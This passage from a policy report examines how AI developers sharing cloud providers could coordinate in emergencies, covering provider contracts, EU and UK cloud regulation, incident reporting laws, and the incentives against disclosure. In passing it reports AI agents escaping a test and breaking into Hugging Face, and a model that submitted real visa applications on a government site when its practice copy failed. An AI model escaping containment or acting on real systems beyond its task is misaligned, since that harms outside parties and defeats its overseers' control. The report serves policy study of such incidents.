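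Google's addendum and AWS's European one leave similar gaps for tenants. Both cover breaches of the provider's own security. If an intruder got into one tenant's account with a stolen password, neither clause would require the provider to warn other tenants, even if the intruder was trying the same method on them. AWS's European terms also exclude failed attacks, and therefore many near misses. Neither company commits to a deadline in hours. A warning that took a day could be legally prompt and still come too late to contain agents as fast as OpenAI's.

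Both companies specify that a notice is not an admission of fault, which would help in an emergency by removing one reason to delay it. The delivery terms are less helpful because, under the standard agreement, a notice from AWS takes effect when AWS sends the email, "whether or not you actually receive the email". A joint plan would therefore need a named person who answers the phone.

### Telling the neighbours

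AWS may not disclose a customer's content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. Content includes the customer's stored software and data and the results of its computations, so AWS could not pass one developer's files to another, even to help trace an intruder. Google must handle a customer's data according to the customer's instructions, and the standard instructions cover only providing, securing and monitoring the services.

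These clauses probably leave room for an anonymous warning. A description of how an attack worked isn't necessarily a customer's content, and AWS excludes permissions, access rules and labels from its definition of content. AWS could therefore tell its other tenants what to look for without naming the victim. But anonymity may not protect the victim much, because only a few companies rent computing on this scale.

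The contract also bars customers from disclosing non-public information about AWS's technology or its other customers during its term and for five years afterwards. A developer that received a private warning might therefore need permission before passing it to a rival that uses the same service.

### Cutting off a tenant

AWS can suspend all or part of a customer's service as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk or "could adversely impact" its systems or another customer's. It doesn't have to wait for harm or ask the other tenants. The suspended customer still owes any fees it incurs and gets no credit for the time it was suspended. If the problem can't be fixed, or hasn't been fixed after 30 days, AWS may end the contract immediately.

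Suspending a developer's whole account might lock its security staff out of the machines they were investigating, and would stop a product that many people use. AWS can instead suspend part of an account, so AWS and the developer could agree beforehand which machines to isolate first.

Providers can also suspend customers for financial reasons. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that Google Cloud widened its grounds for doing so in September 2026. Google may now suspend some customers that it reasonably considers a risk of non-payment, as well as those that have paid late. A developer in financial trouble could therefore lose access to its machines for reasons unrelated to safety, and a plan that relied on them would fail.

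OpenAI and Anthropic may have negotiated quite different terms. AWS's standard documents allow for another agreement in their place, and a customer that commits billions of dollars has the bargaining power to ask for one. The standard contracts cannot show the terms of private deals that would matter most in an emergency:

- how soon a developer would hear that somebody had stolen its weights
- whether the provider has to consult it before a suspension
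- what it may learn about its neighbours
- who gets machines first in a shortage

Anyone drafting a joint plan would have to get those answers from the companies themselves.

### Why the provider is the natural coordinator

If two developers each notice one strange log-in, both might dismiss it, but the cloud provider could see both attempts against the same equipment and recognise an attack. The provider is also the only party that can repair a fault in the management layer, as AWS's engineers had to do during its outage in October 2025.

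The provider already has a contract with every tenant, so the competing developers would not need to agree with each other before anyone could act. AWS requires customers to give reasonable help in tracing any problem it thinks comes from their content. The operator of a British nuclear site has somewhat similar power over its tenants, but a regulator backs that power, while a cloud provider can rely only on its contract.

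Speed may be the best argument for giving the provider this role. The provider can isolate machines in minutes, while a committee of competitors would probably take longer just to convene. In a fire, a power failure or a fault in shared software, tenants have little reason to want anyone else in charge. The provider also wants everyone working again, since it loses business and reputation during an outage.

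### What the provider can't see

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from a model. A provider can measure how much computing a tenant uses and where its network traffic goes, but it can't easily tell whether a model is taking a test or escaping from one. Developers control their own operating systems and applications, and AWS agrees not to look at their content except as needed to run the service or obey the law. The commands of the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 might have looked to a cloud provider much like those of OpenAI's own administrators.

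The developer would therefore have to raise the alarm and work out what its model was doing, while the provider blocked the routes out. This division of labour is workable, but it depends on the developer telling the provider promptly. A coordinator outside OpenAI could not have acted on early signs that only OpenAI's staff had seen.

Giving the provider broader permission to monitor models would help it notice an escape. It would also expose a developer's most valuable secrets to a company that may be a competitor, and create another system worth attacking.

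### When the provider has its own interests

Sometimes the provider will be the source of the emergency, as Currenta was in Leverkusen, and will have the same reason to play it down. It may also owe the tenant comparatively little. Under its standard agreement, AWS generally isn't liable for lost profits or the value of a customer's content, and it caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If somebody stole a developer's weights through AWS's mistake, the developer would bear most of the loss. AWS's reputation would still suffer, so it has a strong reason to prevent a theft but a weaker reason to publicise one.

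Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have interests in what happens to their tenants, since all three supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it. A provider that took charge of an emergency response might learn how a rival's systems work and where they are weak. AWS promises not to use a customer's content or individual usage data to compete with that customer, although both sides remain free to build competing products. That promise would be hard to apply to a decision about whose machines to restore first, which could help a competitor without anyone misusing data.

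A provider that owns part of a developer has a reason to help it through an emergency, but it may hesitate to warn the developer's rivals about a theft if the news would lower the value of its shares. Even a provider with no shares could face a conflict like Defra's, because it depends on its tenants' fees.

A provider that favoured itself would risk losing customers who found out. But tenants have to trust a coordinator before the emergency, when they decide how much to tell it. Google Cloud can reject a customer's chosen auditor if the auditor competes with Google. Anthropic or OpenAI could reasonably be just as wary of letting Google, a competitor, direct their emergency response.

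The conflict matters less when the plan leaves little to decide. For example, the provider could follow an order of priority that the tenants had already accepted, and an outside body could later check whether it did. The conflict matters most after a theft, when somebody has to judge whether the provider was at fault and decide how much to tell everyone else.

### More than one landlord

A developer that rents from several cloud providers has no single site operator. Anthropic uses at least four large providers. If an intruder stole credentials that worked on all of them, each provider would see only its own part of the attack, even if it did its job perfectly, and only Anthropic could put the parts together. Meanwhile, Amazon might notice the same intruder trying to get into OpenAI's account, an attempt Anthropic couldn't see.

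The gap shows up even in a simple example. Suppose four developers each rent from the same four providers:

4 developers × 4 providers = 16 contracts

None of the sixteen contracts joins any of the six possible pairs of developers or six possible pairs of providers. A warning between rival developers would have to pass through a provider that owes both of them confidentiality, or go outside the contracts. AWS's standard agreement also gives third parties almost no rights, so one tenant could not use it to enforce another's security duties.

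If each provider were the coordinator for its own cloud, there would therefore be several coordinators, and they would need an agreement with each other. The providers also compete for tenants.

### How the EU supervises clouds for banks

Banks have a similar problem, and governments have done more about it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), regulators worried about an outage at a technology provider used by many banks.

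DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Three European supervisors, including the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), used those registers to start identifying critical providers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Nobody keeps a comparable register for AI developers.

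The first list, published in November 2025, names 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, telephone companies and the data centre owner Equinix (ESMA, *List of designated CTPPs*). Each must provide a legal entity as a contact point, pay annual fees and submit to assessment by the supervisors, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

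DORA handles incidents mostly through the banks. A bank must report a major incident to its own regulator. The bank's contract with its provider must require the provider to help with incidents involving the provider's service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports an important function, the provider must also report developments that could seriously affect the service.

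DORA takes a similar approach to testing. Authorities select certain financial firms for realistic simulated attacks, normally at least every three years, and providers of the services being tested must take part. If a test might harm a provider's other customers or expose their data, DORA allows several financial firms to share one pooled test, led by one of them. This is close to a joint exercise among rivals, and AI developers that share a cloud provider would recognise the concern about harm to other customers.

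### Britain's more direct approach

Britain puts the duties on the provider itself. The Treasury designates "critical third parties", and three financial regulators oversee them jointly. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle came under the regime on 13 July 2026.

The *Critical Third Parties Instrument 2024* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the regulators, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the regulators and the affected firms "as soon as is practicable". The report must describe the disruption, its cause if known, what the provider is doing about it and how long recovery should take. The provider must update the regulators and firms after significant changes, and later explain the root causes and the chance of a repeat. Incidents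 include serious threats to the confidentiality of a firm's data, so the duty covers theft as well as outages.

The provider names the affected firms only to the regulators, so a bank can learn about an incident without being told which competitors are in difficulty. AI developers could use the same arrangement if they had a body they trusted to hold the names.

Within 12 months of designation, a provider must have an incident playbook that sets out how it will respond and support the affected firms. It must also rehearse the playbook with a representative sample of those firms, and repeat the exercise at least every two years. Afterwards it reports to the regulators and gives its customers the results. For the four clouds, the first exercise is due by July 2027, so it is too early to judge how well the system works.

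| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Large clouds designated | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, in November 2025 | The same four, from July 2026 |
| Incident notices | Banks report to regulators, while contracts require providers to help and inform banks | Providers report to regulators and affected firms |
| Joint testing | Providers join selected firms' simulated attacks, and firms may pool a test | Providers rehearse with a sample of firms at least every two years |

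The British rules are closer to a joint emergency plan than DORA is, though the provider writes the playbook and the banks don't have to agree to it. As at a nuclear site, the law makes one organisation responsible and requires rehearsals to test whether the others can do their part.

### Why AI developers aren't covered

Both systems exist to protect the financial sector. The FCA can make these rules only for services to financial firms, and the UK government says this oversight does not extend to the providers' wider operations. If one fault at AWS stopped a bank and OpenAI at once, AWS might have to report to the bank and its regulators within hours. OpenAI would have no right under these rules to see the report or take part in the next exercise, though it might still benefit from any repairs that followed.

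Financial regulators already had authority over banks and a clear reason to act, because a cloud failure could shake confidence in the whole financial system. AI developers have no equivalent of a banking licence to which lawmakers could easily add a duty to keep a register of suppliers or rehearse for emergencies. A theft of model weights could also be extremely serious without affecting banks.

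Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI companies as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The first four companies designated are all cloud providers, but the government can add others. A designated AI developer would owe duties to the banks that use its models, but the rules wouldn't protect the developer itself. It would still have to take reasonable steps to make its essential suppliers cooperate with it and give the regulators information. Those suppliers would probably include its cloud provider, so the rules could improve coordination between the two companies for the developer's services to banks.

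## What do AI developers already share and report about incidents?

The financial rules on cloud providers give OpenAI and Anthropic no right to be told about a fault that threatens both them and a bank. By December 2026, the arrangements for AI developers themselves included a voluntary agreement to share safety information, reporting laws in Europe and California, and a White House instruction to disclose incidents immediately. Nearly all the compulsory ones require a company to report to a government, so a rival or cloud provider exposed to the same fault may have to wait for a public announcement.

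### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main arrangement between rivals is the information-sharing agreement of March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum has tried it out among its six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. What they share must fall into one of three categories:

- flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, such as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards
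- threats of unauthorised access to models or tampering with them, including who the attackers are and how they work
- "capabilities of concern", abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

The agreement lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use a rival's warning to improve its monitoring or to look for the same flaw in its own systems. It may also create training data to fix a known safety gap, but it may not use what it learns to build a better product. American electricity companies accepted similar limits when they agreed to help each other respond to cyberattacks.

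Because the agreement is voluntary, each member decides what to share and when. The Forum's brief of May 2026 gives no deadline for warning other members. It calls the first year's results promising, citing "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies and practical resources for dealing with misuse. But it gives no examples of the improvements and no count of the exchanges, so outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own assessment of how well the agreement works.

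Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other members, so some warnings can reach a cloud provider. An intruder trying to steal model weights through a provider's management layer would count as a threat. A power failure or a broken database would probably not fit any of the categories, even if it interrupted several members' work at once.

SpaceX and Oracle, which also supply leading developers, are not members of the group. Neither is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked after escaping from a test in July 2026. Even a prompt warning to every member would not have reached Hugging Face.

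The Forum wants to include more AI companies and explore sharing with governments. It also wants to keep sharing separate from formal reporting, because companies would say less to each other if an informal warning could trigger a legal duty. It considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses, which formal rules often leave out.

### Reporting laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is one way to show compliance with the Act. Most of the leading American developers signed it, although xAI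 signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law fairly closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting.

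The 2025 texts set these deadlines for a first report:

| Rule | What has happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
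| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | A safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident or concludes that one has occurred, so a company that fails to recognise an incident can go weeks without reporting it and still comply. Under the EU code, the company must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

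None of the three laws requires a developer to notify its cloud provider or its rivals. California's emergency office will publish an annual summary from 2027, but only with anonymous, combined information. A rival might learn from it that several thefts had occurred, but too late to check for the same intruder. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a cloud provider that noticed one could presumably report it to the state. But the law doesn't require the state to warn the other tenants.

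### What the laws did about the July escape

California and the EU treated the Hugging Face break-in, which crossed from one company's systems into another's, differently under these laws. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That threshold depends largely on physical harm, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

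GovAI, a research organisation, also notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation. OpenAI's investigation was voluntary and limited in scope. The public learned about this and other recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into. GovAI sees this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting laws. Developers may also have reported some of those incidents to the authorities confidentially, even if they said nothing publicly.

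Even if every deadline had applied and been met, it would have done little for Hugging Face, whether the deadlines had started on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet, or on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in.

| Deadline | Counted from 8 July | Counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 11 July | 23 July |
| 5 days | 13 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | 23 July | 4 August |

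The break-in started on 11 July. Even if OpenAI had recognised the escape immediately, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting it to the state would have fallen on the day the agents got into Hugging Face. Counted from 20 July, every deadline falls after OpenAI had told both Hugging Face and the public. These deadlines may suit an authority that wants to understand an incident, but a neighbour trying to stop one needs a warning within hours.

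However, OpenAI's public account helped other developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers quickly found similar incidents at other companies that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three of its own. This is probably the best evidence that telling rivals about an incident is useful, because they found similar incidents in their own records once they knew what to look for. A private warning might have started those searches sooner.

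Matias and Zhang also worry about incidents outside the leading companies. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a self-spreading program, that adapts as it moves from device to device. A cloud provider's smaller tenants could run such models without being frontier developers, so laws aimed at frontier developers would not require them to report anything.

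### Harm that builds up slowly

Reporting laws work best for one serious event with a clear beginning. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. Five qualified for full escalation, two qualified for a lower level of alert, and three needed no response. The criteria worked reliably for events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack but worked less well for harms that accumulate.

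At the peak of one incident, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, but millions together could score four or five. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding smaller ones together. The AI Act recognises that harm can spread widely but doesn't explain how to detect a pattern. By contrast, EU rules require financial firms to combine technology incidents that have the same root cause.

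Some harms have no start date, so a rule that depends on when an incident began is of little use for them. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies monitor such harms the way banks monitor fraud, by measuring the normal level of a harm and raising the alarm when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. They admit that companies would first need common definitions, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things.

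The study applied its own criteria to the incidents, while its criticism of the laws comes mainly from reading them. That criticism is a good argument about the laws' design, but it doesn't show how many incidents the laws have missed.

The same weakness matters for developers that share a cloud. No law requires a tenant to report a single failed log-in, so if an intruder tried the same stolen password on eight tenants, the authorities would have no reports to combine.

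Gomez and colleagues also found that most of the triggers apply only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it leads to harm, which the developer may be unable to see because it happens on somebody else's computers. The EU code's five-day deadline specifically mentions theft of weights, but the AI Act's definition of a serious incident generally requires harm. SB 53 has one trigger that doesn't require harm, which is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls.

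International health rules require countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues would treat stolen model weights and loss of control over a model the same way. A list of events that must always be reported would also suit a shared cloud, since tenants need to hear about a theft before anyone uses what was stolen.

### The White House accord

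The American federal government had no reporting law for AI developers in 2026, so it relied on voluntary agreements. In August the leading companies accepted a framework for government review of their models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a public agreement called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. The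 controls should monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody announced a way to enforce it, though the text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December the White House set a 31 December deadline for hiring the auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

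These promises may prevent some incidents, but they are about how each company supervises itself. An auditor who found a serious weakness at OpenAI would report it to OpenAI's board, and Anthropic might have the same weakness and never hear about the finding.

### An instruction to report immediately

The White House asked for more after an accident at Anthropic. One of the company's models was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form during a test. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The model sent 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised.

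Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation for every AI company. Its statement included no penalty for ignoring the demand, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

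The task force announced the duty before anyone had designed a way to comply with it. A few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to create a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. Reporting "immediately" is much faster than reporting within 15 days, but companies still have to notice an incident first, and know whether it counts and whom to call. The State Department heard about the first application about five months after the model sent it.

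Anthropic's public report didn't name the systems its models had used. Rivals could still learn from it that a model might leave a broken practice site for the real one, and check whether their own tests allowed this. The owner of an affected system needed more detail, and in the case of the visa forms, Anthropic gave that detail directly to the State Department. Dividing the information this way is sensible, though no rule required Anthropic to tell its rivals anything.

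*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported at the end of November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, while governments pressed for change. Australia plans to make reporting compulsory after an OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare statistics portal without permission in June. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) says that legislation expected in early 2027 would create an AI safety regulator and require rapid incident reports. Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none is law.

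### A standards body run by the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing a body to set common safety standards. They started before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he compared this to cooperation among airlines.

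Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The planners based it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf.

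The proposed authority may be weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. The three AI companies plan to start without government oversight, and nobody has set out what powers the authority would have. The companies originally wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

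According to a Chinese account of the plan by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planners also haven't settled who can join, whether the authority would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre. They expect Meta and many developers of open models to be absent from the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the standards could keep competitors out. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

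A common standard for incident reports could still help rivals a good deal, because a developer could compare a warning with its own records much faster. But the standard wouldn't determine who receives the reports. The authority might send them to the government, keep them, or pass warnings to other members, and only the last option would alert neighbouring developers.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their findings. They were reportedly close to another testing agreement in autumn 2026. These tests can find a flaw before it causes an incident, and they put the two safety teams in contact, but they wouldn't alert Anthropic to an ongoing intrusion at OpenAI.

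The companies taking part vary from one arrangement to the next:

| Company | Forum's sharing agreement | White House accord | Planning the standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceXAI | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
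| Oracle | No | No | No |

Google is the only large cloud provider in all three groups. Microsoft and Amazon take part only in the sharing agreement. A joint emergency plan for a shared cloud would need the provider as well as the tenants, so none of these groups could adopt one for every cloud without bringing in other companies.

### A joint announcement about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public, and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

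The US government had begun to act before the announcement. Hashim and colleagues reported that the National Security Agency was urging immediate upgrades to cryptography after hearing from the two companies. It also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their own move to newer standards, which they say the weaknesses don't affect.

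A cloud provider reading the statement would learn that it should upgrade sooner, but not which of its systems to fix first. This may be the right compromise when more detail would help attackers, and the provider can still start upgrading. The case shows that the two companies can agree on how much to disclose and whom to tell first, at least when they have time to discuss it.

Disclosing a research finding is much easier than disclosing one's own failure. The weaknesses were in algorithms that other people had designed, so neither company had to admit a mistake, and the discovery showed how capable their models were. Since both companies had found the weaknesses, neither could expect to keep them secret for long, and a joint statement avoided a race to publish. Software researchers have also long told the owner of a flaw about it before making it public.

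A company that disclosed its model's escape would reveal its own poor security, perhaps to customers and regulators, while it was still working out what had happened. It may also not know that it has something to disclose. In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the break-in on the day it made the connection, so a habit of open disclosure would not have made that warning come any earlier.

### Published plans for responding

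SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Outsiders can compare these frameworks, but each one covers only its own company's response, so the gap between companies that Mengesha identified remains.

In October three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends written procedures, rehearsals and relationships with outside helpers formed before an incident. Developers could follow all of this advice without rehearsing with other developers who share their cloud infrastructure.

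The auditors due by the end of December could make individual plans more reliable by asking whether each developer has tried out its plan, much as British inspectors watch exercises at nuclear sites. But auditors working for one company can't easily test what would happen at another. If OpenAI's plan relied on Microsoft isolating some machines within ten minutes, someone would have to check with Microsoft that it could do so.

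### Who hears about an incident

Developers' duties to report incidents are mostly to governments. Rival developers get information through the Forum's voluntary agreement or public announcements. Under its standard contract, a cloud provider mainly has to report breaches of its own security. No arrangement requires a developer to promptly warn everyone exposed to the same fault.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | What triggers it | Who hears, and when | Does a rival or cloud provider hear? |
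|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Six companies, voluntarily | A member's decision to share a flaw, threat or dangerous capability | Other members, with no published deadline | Yes, if it is a member and the affected company chooses to share |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of the most capable models | A serious incident | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, within 2 to 15 days under the code | No duty to tell them |
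| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only through an anonymous annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A safety incident | The state, within 72 hours | No duty to tell them |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Regular audits and reviews | Each company's own board | No |
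| White House instruction | All AI companies, with no stated penalty | An incident involving their models | The federal government, immediately | No known duty to tell them |
| Proposed standards authority | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cryptography statement | Anthropic and OpenAI, on one occasion | A research discovery | The US government first, then the public | Yes, but without the technical details |

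## Why do AI developers withhold incidents, and does competition law stop them sharing?

AI developers withhold incidents mainly because a warning hurts the company that sends it and mostly helps its rivals. Competition law is a smaller obstacle than public debate suggests. In the United States and the European Union, sharing a technical warning about an attack carries little legal risk, but agreeing with rivals to delay a product is very risky.

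### What a warning costs the sender

A company that admits to a break-in may lose customers to a rival that has had one and kept quiet. It may also give up new business by warning a rival. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about an intruder and OpenAI avoids an outage, Anthropic loses the chance to win over customers an outage would have frustrated. Power companies that lend crews after a storm rarely give up business this way.

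A written notice can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose a developer tells its rivals that an intruder used a flaw the developer's staff had known about for a month. A customer suing over stolen data would want that notice, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to delay sending it until they know all the facts, which could take weeks.

Investors give Anthropic another reason to withhold incidents, since a theft of model weights could sharply lower what they would pay for its shares. The company's lawyers would also have to consider whether investors are entitled to know about any incident serious enough to tell a rival. If they are, a private warning to a rival might soon become public.

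Disclosing an incident can also attract regulators. Soon after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications by mistake, the White House told every AI company to report such incidents immediately. That may well have been good for the public, but companies will probably take it into account when deciding whether to volunteer their next incident.

Silence sometimes also protects other people from attackers, so OpenAI had a decent reason to tell only JFrog about the flaw in its software store. But that reason no longer applies once a fix is available, whereas the commercial reasons for silence can last for years.

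### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

The stated reason for the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was to protect trade secrets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

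METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removed material as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to justify the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was highly commercially sensitive and that Anthropic could not share it even with the committee. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

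METR was studying the pace of research, not an accident, but the case shows how a commercial reason and a safety reason can support the same redaction. Anthropic wants the industry to slow down and also wants to stay ahead of OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and Anthropic may not be able to either.

METR's way of handling withheld evidence could be useful after an incident. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Most incident notices should need fewer redactions, because a rival would learn very little about training a better model from a stolen password or an attacker's network address.

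### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the information was.

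The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

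They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers and published it on 8 October, the day before OpenAI's statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In it, they warned that the way people inside and outside the company had talked about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, an engineer at OpenAI who spots an intruder overnight and thinks Anthropic should know now has a good reason to wait for permission. If the researchers broke a clear policy, staff need to know exactly where the limits are, and if they didn't, even contact that seemed to be part of the job can end a career. A plan that says who may share what with whom would help in either case.

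### Who pays for being prepared?

Mengesha argues that AI companies also underinvest in preparing for emergencies, because they profit from speed and market share, while society as a whole benefits from their ability to absorb a shock. A company that prepares may have to slow development, release a model less widely or keep people and equipment on standby. Because many organisations share the benefits, each company is tempted to leave the preparation to others.

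Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a standby team costs 6 and would save each of eight tenants 2:

8 × 2 = 16 saved in total, for a cost of 6

The team is worth having, but no tenant would pay 6 alone to save itself 2. If all eight split the bill, each pays 0.75 to save 2. If there were only two tenants and the team saved each of them 8, either would pay for it alone. A cloud with a few very large tenants may therefore have less of this problem than the AI industry as a whole.

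Mengesha also gives reasons why a company might avoid a detailed plan even if it cost nothing to write. A developer that states exactly what would make it act loses room to bargain with regulators and competitors. It might also set a trigger that is too sensitive, and frequent false alarms would damage its credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. A trigger that is too hard to reach would let harm build up unnoticed. The developer must also constantly maintain the warning signs, or monitoring declines into occasional checks that come too late to help.

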